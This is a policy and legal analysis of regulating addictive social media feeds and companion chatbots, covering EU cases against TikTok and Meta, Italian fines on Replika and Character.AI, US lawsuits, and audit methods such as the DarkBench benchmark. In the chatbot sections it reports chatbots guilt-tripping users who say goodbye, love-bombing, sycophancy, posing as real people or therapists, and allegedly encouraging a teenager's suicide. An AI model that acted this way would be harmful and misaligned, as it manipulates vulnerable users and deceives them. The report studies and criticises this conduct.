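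*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the most detail on the evidence. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and complied with TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They also found that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" option stops working after a while.

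One official said the investigators had not needed access to the exact algorithm. This is encouraging for cases about other adaptive systems, because an authority can record what a system shows people without explaining how it made each choice. But the test methods are secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers cannot yet judge how realistic the test accounts were. TikTok has a right to examine the evidence and will probably focus on that question.

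The findings match earlier work by Amnesty International. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that two Amnesty studies documented how the feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. The studies and the Commission's tests are strong evidence of what the feed can show a child, but weaker evidence of how much worse the child feels afterwards. However, a foreseeable risk is enough under Articles 34 and 35.

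TikTok may have better evidence of the effect. After the company began testing ways to avoid long runs of similar videos, it withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users, according to an internal review reported by Bloomberg in August 2026. Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022 at age 16, was in that group. The feed had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026) describes the questions US senators then sent the company.

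An authority should ask TikTok how the whole control group compared with other users, because the effect of the protection cannot be judged from one death. The comparison might reveal a good deal if TikTok assigned people at random and recorded something relevant, such as searches about self-harm.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. This would help a teenager who lingers on sad videos without wanting more of them, but it would do less for one who asks for extreme dieting videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

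### The parallel proceedings against Meta

The Commission opened its investigation into the protection of minors on Instagram and Facebook in May 2024. In April 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta does too little to enforce its own minimum age of 13 on the two platforms. It issued preliminary findings on addictive design on 10 July.

The preliminary findings against Meta closely resemble the February findings against TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) cites the same four features and the same kinds of evidence. The Commission found that Meta had disregarded available information about minors' use at night and how optimising formats such as reels (short videos) and stories could lead to excessive use. It also found that teenagers could easily dismiss even the time-management tools that Meta activates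 for them by default, and that tips and links in a separate "safety centre" did not sufficiently reduce the risk.

The Commission's proposed remedy for Meta is slightly stricter than the one for TikTok. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, whereas it had suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll "over time". It also wants Meta to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". A fine could reach $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU*.

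| Findings or proceedings | Company | Subject | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | TikTok | TikTok Lite reward programme | Closed in August 2024 with binding commitments |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, no final decision known |
| April 2026 | Meta | Access by children under 13 | Preliminary findings, no final decision known |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, no final decision known |
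| July 2026 | TikTok | Visibility of minors' accounts | Preliminary findings, no final decision known |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Rabbit holes | Preliminary findings, no final decision known |
| Since May 2024 | Meta | Rabbit holes | Investigation open in July 2026, no findings known |

### Whether the DSA is clear enough to require these changes

The DSA does not define addictive design, and its Articles 34 and 35 do not mention infinite scroll or autoplay. In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Morgan argues that this makes the cases against both companies legally shaky. Under EU law, an authority may penalize a company only for breaking a rule that was clear enough for the company to know what it had to do. A duty to reduce risks to well-being does not obviously require a company to switch off autoplay.

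Morgan adds that the Commission could have solved the problem in advance, because Article 35(3) allows it to publish guidelines on particular risks. It has published none on addictive design in general.

This is a serious objection, but it is weaker for minors than for adults. In the 2025 guidelines under Article 28, the Commission told platforms fairly specifically what it expected for minors, including on autoplay. The guidelines are not binding and concern a different article, but TikTok and Meta could hardly claim they had no warning. The Commission can also answer that it is punishing a poor risk assessment and ineffective safeguards, and that disabling autoplay is only one possible remedy.

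A court is unlikely to settle this soon. Morgan points out that the Commission took about seventeen months to get from preliminary findings to a final decision against X. A similar pace would mean decisions on addictive design in 2027 or later, followed by years of appeals. The X decision also concerned other articles of the DSA, so it gives little guidance on Articles 34 and 35. Morgan therefore expects the companies to negotiate, offering design changes that the Commission makes binding. The TikTok Lite case ended that way. Users may benefit more from a modest change in 2027 than from a court victory in 2031.

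### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, the first of thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals reached a jury in early 2026. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM, or Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled for undisclosed sums before the trial.

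On 25 March, the jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta had blamed a difficult home life, but the jury could accept that this contributed and still find the company liable, because a substantial factor need not be the only or main cause.

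Jurors also heard about Project Myst, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta conducted with the University of Chicago. It found that parental supervision had little connection with how well teenagers controlled their social media use, and that teenagers who had been through stressful events reported less control. The survey cannot show that social media caused the loss of control, but it suggests that Meta had reason to know that some teenagers were more vulnerable than others and that parental controls might not protect them. The Commission makes a similar allegation under Article 35.

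The witnesses disagreed about the word "addiction". Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Kaley, believes social media can cause it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use". The distinction has limited importance for a negligence claim, because a product can do harm without causing a disorder that psychiatrists recognise.

Meta and Google both asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favour. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and both companies appealed in July. Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but the number of pending cases makes the verdict important. Each plaintiff will still have to show what caused their own harm.

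### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, partly based on test accounts that investigators had opened while posing as children. On 24 March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury ruled against Meta on the state's claims under its consumer law, the Unfair Practices Act. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the jury found Meta had knowingly harmred children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram.

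The penalty was $375 million, the statutory maximum of $5,000 for each of about 75,000 violations (Green, 2026, *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*). Counting violations this way let the state obtain a large sum without calculating how much each child had suffered.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided without a jury whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal concept that covers harm to the community. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. On 6 August, he found that they had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among the state's young people. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treating young people. Although news reports called the payment a fine, its purpose is closer to repairing the harm than to punishing Meta.

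The judge also ordered Meta to change its platforms for children in New Mexico. Users under 18 may spend at most 90 hours a month on them, an average of about three hours a day. Meta must display warnings, restrict its AI chatbots, hide the number of likes by default and stop adults from messaging minors they are not connected with. The judge set no deadline for these changes, and Meta said it would appeal.

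However, the judge did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. Huamani and Schuettler report that he thought restricting only Meta's features would put the company at a disadvantage, because other platforms use them too. That concern about competition is fair, but his decision leaves the children with much the same feed for three hours a day. This is less of a problem for the Commission because it is pursuing TikTok and Meta at the same time, under rules that apply to all of the largest platforms.

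### Whether feeds cause psychological harm

The companies can point to a weakness in the science. In a 2023 review, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, although it can harm some of them. Many studies compare heavy and light users at one point in time, so they cannot show whether heavy use or unhappiness came first.

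Researchers who consider the feeds harmful reasonably reply that an average across all teenagers can hide serious effects on a few. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told the Associated Press that there is ample evidence that more vulnerable children are more susceptible to the companies' design features. She also said that evidence for any single feature will be weaker, because the combination matters. This makes a ban on only autoplay harder to justify, but it supports the Commission's decision to consider four features together.

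Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, went further, saying that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations have played a very important role in problematic use and, through it, in mental health problems. The effect on problematic use is easier to demonstrate than the effect on mental health. A company can switch off autoplay for a random group of users and see within days whether their sessions become shorter, but depression may develop over months and has many causes.

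Meta has studied the second step too. According to a court filing by US school districts, which became public in November 2025, a 2020 study called Project Mercury found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts accuse Meta of suppressing the result. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had stopped using Facebook, so those who expected to feel better may have been more likely to say they did. The study also tested quitting Facebook altogether, so it reveals little about the effect of infinite scroll or any other single feature.

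The evidence is stronger for some legal claims than for others. It supports the view that these designs create a foreseeable risk, particularly for vulnerable teenagers, and the DSA requires little more than that. It is weaker on how much of New Mexico's mental health crisis Meta caused. In an individual case such as Kaley's, general research can show only that the harm was possible, so the jury has to rely on her own history to decide whether the designs caused it.

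### Immunity and free speech

The companies also argue that these lawsuits are about content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The companies reason that a feed without videos would harm nobody, so any harm must come from the videos users post. Kaley's lawyers answered that they were suing over features such as autoplay, which Meta and YouTube had designed and which work the same way whatever the next video contains.

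Biedscheid accepted a similar argument in New Mexico because the state's claim concerned "various platform designs and features, rather than third-party content", according to the order as quoted by Green. In November 2023, however, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, had ruled in a large group of related lawsuits that Section 230 barred claims over feeds without a beginning or end but allowed others, such as those over inadequate parental controls.

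The argument about design is strongest for autoplay and notifications and weakest for rabbit holes, where the harm depends on the videos' content. The Commission does not face this obstacle because, although the DSA also limits platforms' liability for users' posts, Articles 34 and 35 apply to the companies' own systems and expressly include recommender systems.

The free speech argument is that choosing and arranging posts is expression, like editing a newspaper, so the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court largely accepted this for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards. It expressly did not decide whether the same applies to algorithms that respond only to how users behave online. A feed that ranks videos mainly by expected viewing time comes close to that description. TikTok or Meta can strengthen its free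 speech claim by emphasising the editorial judgement in its feed, but doing so makes it harder to argue that users simply get what they choose to watch.

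## Replika and Character.AI: cases about companion chatbots

A companion chatbot writes every message itself, for one person, rather than selecting other people's posts as a social media feed does. Its provider therefore cannot blame other users for the content. The app usually stores both sides of the conversation, which gives investigators a better record than they have of a feed. Yet the main cases that have ended did not decide whether a chatbot unlawfully manipulated anyone. Italy's data protection authority fined the companies behind Replika and Character.AI under privacy rules, and the best-known American lawsuit ended in a settlement.

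### How companion apps work and make money

A companion app runs on a language model, which writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model retains nothing between replies, so each time the app sends it a description of the character, the latest messages and some saved facts about the user. If the fifteen-year-old in the bedtime conversation mentions a test on Monday, the app can save that, and on Thursday the chatbot can ask how it went.

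Replika gives each user a companion that can act as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Character.AI offers a large number of characters, many created by users, including fictional heroes and supposed psychologists.

Both apps sell subscriptions. Every reply uses computing power, so a subscriber who chats all night costs more to serve than one who chats for ten minutes. But people attached to a character are probably more likely to keep paying, and their conversations can help improve the model. Replika's American owner, Luka, refined its model with users' reactions, such as "love" or "meaningless", and with short pieces of conversation with names removed, according to the Italian decision on the app, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

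Much of the criticism concerns simulated affection. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after months of using Character.AI, told US senators that its makers had designed chatbots to "love bomb" users, meaning to overwhelm them with affection (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She also alleged that the chatbots' memory captures a psychiatric profile of children. A chatbot that remembers users' worries can comfort them better, but it can also plead more effectively with them to stay when they want to leave.

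Luka put Replika's romantic content behind a paywall and told the Italian authority that this protected minors, because a payment card provides some evidence of age. That is plausible, but the paywall also lets the company sell intimacy to people who have become attached to the chatbot. In a January 2025 complaint to the FTC, advocacy groups alleged that Replika promoted upgrades during especially emotional or sexual conversations.

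Other messages are meant to bring users back after they have left. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to message people unprompted. Meta confirmed that it was testing this and said a chatbot would send such messages only to people who had written to it at least five times in the previous 14 days. This limit prevents the chatbots from spamming strangers, but it also means the messages go to the people who already use the chatbots most.

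### Italy's emergency block on Replika

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot has to process what users type in order to answer them, so the order effectively shut Replika down there.

After seeing press reports about Replika and making preliminary checks, the Garante suspected that nothing kept children out and that the chatbot gave them unsuitable replies. Its president used an emergency procedure to impose the block before a full investigation. Luka complied by blocking the app and the website in Italy.

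In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend the block on six conditions. Luka had to show people an updated privacy notice before they registered, ask for their age, and stop rejected children from immediately trying again with a different date of birth. It also had to make it easy for users to exercise their data rights, and submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate replies.

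None of these conditions limited how affectionate the chatbot could be with adults. Luka itself offered to end sexual conversations in Italy and to provide a free version and a paid version with romantic content.

Luka also removed sexual role play for users elsewhere in February 2023, then restored it for existing users in March. In the meantime, some users described the change in their companion as losing a partner. An authority that orders sudden changes to a companion app could cause similar distress, so it should consider giving adult users some warning, unless the danger is too urgent.

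### The €5 million decision

The Garante decided the case on 10 April 2025 and announced a €5 million fine on 19 May. It assessed Replika as it stood on the day of the block, more than two years earlier.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. Replika's privacy notice mentioned contracts, consent and other legal authorisation, but did not explain which basis applied to which use. It gave no basis for using conversations to develop the language model. The Garante could establish both omissions by reading the notice.

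The notice had other faults. It was only in English, did not state how long Luka kept data, and could mislead users about transfers to the United States. It told children under 13 not to submit data, but did not make clear that the service was only for adults.

The third group of violations concerned age checks. Luka claimed that the app had checked users' ages before the block, but the Garante found that users only had to give their name, email address and gender. Even users who said they were minors could continue. The Garante treated this partly as a breach of data minimisation, the rule that a company may collect only the data it needs. A service for adults does not need children's conversations, so Luka collected too much data by letting children in.

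The Garante dropped one charge, that Luka had broken the GDPR's rules on children's consent, because it concluded that these rules did not apply when Luka did not offer the service to minors. A company could therefore avoid the consent rules by declaring its app to be for adults, but it would then have to make a serious effort to keep children out.

In its decision, the Garante wrote that foreign media reports of self-harm associated with the chatbot supported its allegations, and it considered the risk to children particularly high. It did not investigate whether Replika had caused any of these incidents, and none of the violations depended on whether it had.

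Luka did not reply to the formal charges or ask for a hearing, so the Garante's reasoning faced little opposition at that stage. The company had earlier disputed the Garante's competence, claiming to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have meant that the Dutch authority led the case. Luka provided no evidence for the claim, not even the name of the Dutch company.

The age checks were still inadequate in April 2025. People could get around the 24-hour wait after a failed attempt by using a private browser window and another email address. Children who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter their real one and keep their account. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these and other faults.

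The Garante said in its press release that a court challenge was pending, and its published decision omits the passages on the fine. No outcome of the challenge is known. The Garante also opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained its model. That investigation could examine the app's design more closely than the first case did.

### The €158,000 fine on Character.AI

The Garante opened its case against Character Technologies on 7 November 2024, about two weeks after Garcia sued the company in Florida. It fined the company €158,000 on 3 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* (2026).

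The violations were similar to Luka's. Reuters' *Italy privacy watchdog fines Character.AI owner over age-check failures* lists inadequate information for users, a late risk assessment and the late appointment of an EU representative, and reports that the authority was also concerned about safeguards for minors.

Character Technologies said its system blocked people under 16 in the European Economic Area. But *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele* (Mancino, 2026) reports that in April 2025, a test user in Italy entered an age of 15 and was still able to register. This was the most telling evidence, and the company could hardly attribute it to the user's personality or family life.

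Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026) reports that the Garante ordered Character.AI to make its age checks work, stop rejected minors from registering again, and make minors' profiles private by default. The company had 120 days to report back, which would have ended in early November 2026.

Punto Informatico's *Character.AI non protegge i minori, una multa dal Garante* calls the fine rather trivial for a company with such ambitions. The fine is about a thirtieth of Luka's. One possible reason for the difference is that the Garante found Luka had no properly identified legal basis for its data processing, a serious violation that does not appear in the Character.AI decision. Character Technologies also made improvements during the investigation.

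### What the fines achieved

The Garante did not have to prove that either chatbot manipulated users, changed their decisions or harmed them psychologically. Its evidence was privacy notices, registration tests and the dates of documents. This let the Garante, a national authority, block Replika two years before the AI Act's bans took effect and fine both companies before the Act's investigative powers began in August 2026. The emergency block was especially effective because Luka could not simply pay a fine and continue.

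The orders did little about the emotional pressure the apps put on users. In the 2025 farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika used a manipulative tactic in 31% of its replies to users saying goodbye, and Character.AI did so in 26.5%. Nothing in the Garante's published orders would stop either chatbot from doing this to an adult. Better age checks would protect a fifteen-year-old only by keeping them out of the app or moving them to a safer version.

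Data protection law could support a more ambitious case. The GDPR requires companies to process personal data fairly. Under the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 4/2019, which the Garante cited against Luka, this means, among other things, that companies should not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. An authority could argue that it is unfair for an app to use someone's stored confidences to make them feel guilty about leaving. The authority would need to show how the app used the data, but the GDPR would not require proof of significant harm.

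Authorities could also use the risk assessment requirement, which Character Technologies met late. A company must assess the risks before it starts data processing that is likely to put people at high risk. An authority could ask whether the company considered emotional dependency, what evidence it looked at and what it did about the risk. The requirement will achieve little if authorities check only whether the document exists.

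### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. A different De Freitas worked on the farewell study.

The complaint relied heavily on chat logs. Garcia alleged that chatbots drew her son into sexual conversations, that one presented itself as a romantic partner and another as a therapist, and that the app did not direct him to human help when he wrote about suicide. She also alleged that his final exchange with a character encouraged his suicide. That exchange was ambiguous on its own, so its meaning depended on the earlier conversations.

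Her lawyers also described the app's design, alleging that it did not verify ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and had no way for users to report problems or exclude indecent content. According to the complaint, the companies used Sewell's data to hold his attention and so get more data for their models.

Garcia argued under product liability law that the app was defective and that the companies had failed to warn of its dangers. She also claimed negligence, deceptive business practices under Florida's consumer law, and unjust enrichment from her son's subscription fees and data.

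Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case before examining the evidence. It argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, that the app was not a product and that the company had no duty to prevent a user's suicide. In public, it said it cared deeply about users' safety.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. At this stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling shows which legal theories could survive if Garcia proved them. It does not establish what the chatbots did to Sewell.

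On negligence, Conway wrote that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control that risk. On deception, Garcia had alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed them. The judge noted a gap, however, because Garcia had not specifically alleged that he thought the supposed therapists were licensed. A regulator could face the same problem if a chatbot's false statement is shocking but did not deceive the user.

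Conway dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for this kind of claim, and the conduct was directed at her son when she was not present. This old legal claim fits poorly with harm caused by a private conversation on a phone.

The claims against Google also survived. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing infrastructure, and that Google employees had warned about people reading too much into a chatbot's words. The judge accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component or for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any supplier of a language model responsible for other companies' apps. The concern is legitimate, but Garcia alleged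 a much closer relationship than ordinarily exists between a company that sells access to a model and its customer.

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle this case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Garcia's testimony also shows how difficult it can be to get the best evidence. She told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read her son's final words because the company claimed they were trade secrets, although her lawyers had reviewed them. An authority with the power to demand documents could get such evidence more easily than most parents, provided it asked before the company deleted the records.

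### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' words. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed claims over harmful speech, even where the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court rejected a lawsuit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide.

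Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's website. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage".

Free speech advocates strongly disagreed. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises the judge's analysis as cursory, and Goldman considers it obvious that words strung together are speech. They have the better argument on this point. People read a chatbot's messages for their meaning, as they would a novel, and it would be strange if the government could freely censor those messages just because a model generated them.

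But the law does not protect all speech equally. Unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot can reply to a particular person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, which makes the conversation more like an exchange between two people. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to take his own life, partly in text messages, and rejected her free speech defence. That case involved a person who understood the situation, so it does not settle the question for chatbots, but it does show that calling a chatbot's messages speech would not automatically defeat a case.

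False statements in commerce have even less protection, so a consumer authority has a stronger case against a subscription app whose chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist than against one whose chatbot says it will miss the user. The second statement may do more harm to a lonely teenager, but it is harder to separate from fiction.

### Whether a companion app is a product

Product liability can make a company responsible for a defective design even if nobody there was careless. American courts usually apply it to physical objects and not to ideas or words, so it doesn't make a publisher liable for what a novel says.

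Garcia argued that age checks and filters were part of the app's design, not speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Conway largely agreed, treating the app as a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

This distinction works well for a missing age check, because a company can add one without changing what any character says. It works less well for human mannerisms. A character says "I missed you" because of a design choice, but the design consists of words. Goldman argues that the distinction fails entirely, since nobody can discuss the supposed defects without discussing what the app does. That seems too strong, because a court can assess some of what an app does, such as how it registers users, without reading any conversations.

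Goldman also argued that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online. The US Supreme Court weakened this argument a month after Conway's ruling. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors. The ruling does not cover every chatbot, but it makes age checks easier to defend for apps that offer sexual role play.

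The EU's new Product Liability Directive largely settles the product question by expressly covering software, including AI. It allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can presume some of these if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A European family in Garcia's position would therefore face fewer obstacles at the start of a case, though a court could still find that the chatbot did not cause the death.

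### The lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general assistant, not a companion, but some people confide in it. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their claims include product liability, negligence and violations of California's unfair competition law.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. They attribute this to features such as memory, human-like empathy and a tendency to agree with users. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing safety tests for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and of later weakening its rules for conversations about self-harm.

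The plaintiffs' most useful evidence may be OpenAI's own monitoring data. According to the complaint, the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended the conversations. If this is accurate, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have detected the danger, though the data would not show that a different response would have saved him.

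OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had bypassed safeguards and violated the terms of use. His history is relevant to causation, but the terms-of-use argument is weaker, because a rule against use by minors without parental consent protects few children if the company does not enforce it. OpenAI had also acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

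In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned deaths by suicide, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had reinforced their delusions or caused other psychological harm. Most of the people involved were adults, so these cases do not depend on failed age checks. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. The Raine case and these seven were still pending in early 2026.

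In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which was about 1.2 million of its 800 million users each week. This estimate could help both sides. Harm to some of these people was clearly foreseeable, but some would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, so a death after such conversations does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed.

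### State attorneys general and the FTC

Public authorities do not have to wait for a bereaved family to sue. The table shows their main actions up to early 2026.

| Action | Legal basis | Subject | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Snap, January 2025 | Complaint referred to the Justice Department | Alleged risks and harm to young users of the My AI chatbot | No lawsuit known |
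| Utah v. Snap, June 2025 | State consumer and privacy law | Allegedly harmful advice from My AI to minors, and addictive features | Pending |
| Texas inquiry into Meta and Character.AI, August 2025 | State consumer law | Possibly misleading marketing of chatbots as mental health tools | No result known |
| FTC orders to seven companies, September 2025 | Power to carry out studies | Effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers | No report known |
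| Kentucky v. Character Technologies, January 2026 | State consumer and privacy law | Alleged encouragement of self-harm, sexual content and weak age checks | Pending |

Kentucky's case is the closest to Garcia's. The state alleges that Character Technologies presented the app as safe for children even though it knew of the dangers. An authority can test this kind of allegation using the company's marketing and internal documents, without tracing how a particular message affected a particular child.

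Character Technologies had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The company can use this change to argue that a court no longer needs to order others, but not to rebut allegations about earlier years. The change may have protected more children than the Italian fine, if the company can identify who is under 18. New statutes in California and elsewhere require some safeguards directly.

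The FTC was divided over the Snap referral. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, opposed it and called the complaint an affront to the Constitution. He became the FTC's chair days later and then led the agency's broader inquiry into companion chatbots. Snap said the complaint identified no tangible harm and raised serious free speech concerns.

For that inquiry, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information. It asked how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after launch, enforce age limits and use personal data from conversations. These questions suit a case about manipulation because a company's answers might show, for example, that it had tested a clingy character against a neutral one and kept the one people talked to for longer.

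The FTC can use what it learns in a later enforcement case, but the public may wait years for the results. It sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

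## Audits that test how a system behaves

A behavioural audit systematically tests how a chatbot responds to users. An authority can open an account and start testing the same day, while it may wait years for a company's internal documents. De Freitas and colleagues ran a simple audit by sending goodbye messages to six companion apps. Other researchers and campaign groups have tested more chatbots, with longer conversations and users of different ages.

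### How to run an audit

An authority that wants to know whether the app in the bedtime conversation pressures teenagers to stay must first define the conduct clearly enough that two people reading the same reply would usually agree on whether it qualifies. "Manipulative farewell" is too vague. "A reply to a goodbye which implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot" is better, although the testers would still have to decide whether "I'll miss you" counts. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on conversations with simulated teenagers, and its 22 criteria took 11 rounds of review with clinicians to settle.

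Next, the testers write the conversations. A fixed script gives every chatbot the same messages, but stops making sense once a chatbot answers unexpectedly. Many newer audits therefore use a second language model to play the user and adapt each message to the previous reply. This model needs strict instructions. In the child-safety benchmark *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), for example, the simulated child may test the chatbot's limits in only one or two ways per message, and must not become "highly strategic, or adult-like".

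To find out whether the app treats teenagers differently, the testers repeat the same conversations with an adult user, changing as little as possible apart from age. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of age, gender and race in a user's wording consistently influenced the answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, created 190,911 variants of real users' writing requests and found that 34 models gave worse answers when the English was less fluent. An authority could use the same design to test for manipulation, which neither experiment studied. Age is harder to isolate than fluency because teenagers and adults also have different concerns, such as school tests or work deadlines.

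The testers then repeat the conversations many times, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently. Suppose the app makes 15 of 50 teenagers and 10 of 50 adults feel guilty about leaving. The gap of 10 percentage points could be a sign of targeting, but there might be no true difference, because the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about −7 to 27 points. With 60 of 200 teenagers and 40 of 200 adults, the interval would be about 2 to 18 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

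The same arithmetic applies to the farewell study. If each app received 200 of the 1,200 goodbyes, chance could easily explain the difference in how often Replika (31%) and Character.AI (26.5%) used manipulative tactics, but not the difference between Chai (13.5%) and PolyBuzz (59%). Testers also need to vary the conversations, since 200 runs of one script mainly show how an app responds to that script.

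Finally, people or another language model label each reply according to the definition. This may require information about the user. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), answers to health and finance questions scored 5 out of 7 for safety when evaluators ignored who was asking, but 3 when they considered that the user was highly vulnerable.

At least two labellers should judge some of the replies independently. The percentage of replies on which they agree can be misleading if the conduct is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they agree perfectly.

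### A benchmark for dark patterns

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, applied this method to dark patterns in conversation. They sent 660 prompts to 14 language models and collected one reply to each, 9,240 in total. The prompts covered six categories:

- user retention, meaning attempts to create a sense of friendship with the user
- anthropomorphism, where a chatbot presents itself as a person
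- sycophancy, or untruthful agreement with the user
- brand bias in favour of the developer's own products
- sneaking, which means changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it
- harmful content

User retention most resembles the bedtime conversation. In one prompt, a user asked to chat with the model every day because it seemed friendly. Meta's Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus said it could not commit to that.

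The researchers found dark patterns in 48% of the replies, and the averages for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. These figures are based on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two other models also labeled the same replies, and their results differed considerably.

| Replies labelled as dark patterns | Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Labels by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Labels by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
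| All six categories, all models | 32% | 43% | 48% |
| User retention, all models | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| User retention, Llama 3 70B | 87% | 93% | 97% |
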